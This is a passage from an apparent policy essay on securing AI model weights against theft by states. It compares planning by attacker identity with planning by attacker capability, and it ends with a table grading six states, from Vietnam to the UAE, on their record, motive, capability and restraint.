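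Washington's planned penalties are also aimed at other countries. CNAS proposes sanctions for adversarial distillation, but defines it as extraction for a "foreign adversary" or entities under an adversary's control. The US government doesn't use that label for any of the six. An Emirati or South Korean company could do what DeepSeek is accused of and fall outside the definition, although it would still break the AI company's terms and possibly American law.

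### Three ways to draw up the list

Naming the states it worries about can help a company make practical decisions, such as where to open an office, which phishing emails to warn staff about and which employees might come under pressure from a government. But a list of states has the same gaps as the public record, which are probably widest for friendly states. It also goes out of date whenever a government changes its policy, and it could encourage managers to treat nationality as evidence that someone is a threat.

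Planning by capacity avoids most of this. The company decides to stop, say, every OC3 operation and the cheaper OC4 ones, whoever is behind them. It doesn't need to attribute attacks, and it makes no exception for friendly states. Anthropic's September report supports this approach, concluding that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is responsible. If defenders can't tell a state from a talented individual, it makes little sense to protect the weights against one and not the other. The weakness of this method is that it ignores motive, so a small company with an unremarkable model could spend a fortune defending against attackers who would never target it.

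The remaining option is to leave weaker states out because stronger thieves matter more. Banerjee reasons similarly in a footnote about AI tools that might let "low-capable actors" steal weights, and isn't concerned about these actors because nation states would be worse. But the footnote compares amateurs with states and doesn't suggest ignoring Vietnam or Pakistan. Someone else could extend the reasoning to weaker states by arguing that China is the worst case and defences against China would also stop Vietnam, so Vietnam adds nothing to the plan.

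Leaving weaker states out of the plan works for a company that can stop China. But the Financial Times's sources describe something close to a company that can stop only weaker attackers. For now, China may well get into such a company whatever it does. The measures the company can finish this year, such as removing stray copies of the weights, mostly affect whether anyone else gets in too, and it would have little reason to hurry with those measures if its plan left out weaker states.

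A second theft would do further harm. If China stole a model, it would have good reasons to keep the copy to itself. Pakistan or Turkey, if they had a copy, would have different enemies and perhaps poorer security. The Russian group that spent two years inside Storm-0156's servers could have taken whatever the Pakistanis had stolen. Those who would leave out weaker states are right that losing a model to China would probably be worse, but losing it to several more governments would still do more harm.

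Attackers' capacity is a better basis than their names for deciding how much protection to buy. Names are still worth keeping in a private annex to guide travel, hiring support and staff warnings. The grades below are meant for that annex. A strong grade suggests that an attempt is more likely, except in the restraint column, where it suggests that one is less likely.

| State | Record | Motive | Capability | Use | Restraint | Confidence |
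|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Strong: several foreign companies, though often for leverage | Moderate: interest in its neighbours' secrets; open models meet many needs | Moderate: OC3, sometimes lower OC4 | Moderate: could run and adapt a copy | Moderate: relies on exports to the US | Moderate: long public record, but none on models |
| Pakistan | Weak on companies; strong on Indian government and military files | Moderate: military rivalry with India, and little prospect of building its own model | Weak to moderate: persistent, careless, some physical access | Weak to moderate: could run a copy, but little more | Weak to moderate: fewer technology ties to lose | Moderate on capability; low on motive |
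| Turkey | Weak: companies mostly as a way to reach people | Moderate: arms industry and regional disputes | Moderate: good at exploiting suppliers | Moderate: could run and adapt a copy | Moderate: a NATO member that has defied Washington before | Low: much of its hacking may go unreported |
| India | Weak to moderate: arms makers, for unclear purposes | Moderate: rivalry with China and Pakistan, and large AI ambitions | Moderate: busy groups with mostly ordinary tools | Moderate to strong: many engineers and a shared national pool of accelerators | Strong: Western clients and US ties | Low: researchers seldom name the state |
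| South Korea | Weak to moderate: disputed reports of spying for an arms sale; uncertain hacking cases | Weak to moderate: can build or buy good models | Moderate: zero-day in widely used office software, if the attribution is right | Strong: the most hardware likely to be under its own control | Strong: American ally that depends on American chips | Low: weak attribution |
| UAE | Weak: one attempted break-in at an arms maker, purpose unknown | Moderate: very ambitious, but can pay for access | Moderate to strong: Windows zero-day, and money to buy more | Strong: ample money, though Americans are to run its largest site | Strong: could lose its supply of chips | Low: few known cases, and researchers rarely name the state |
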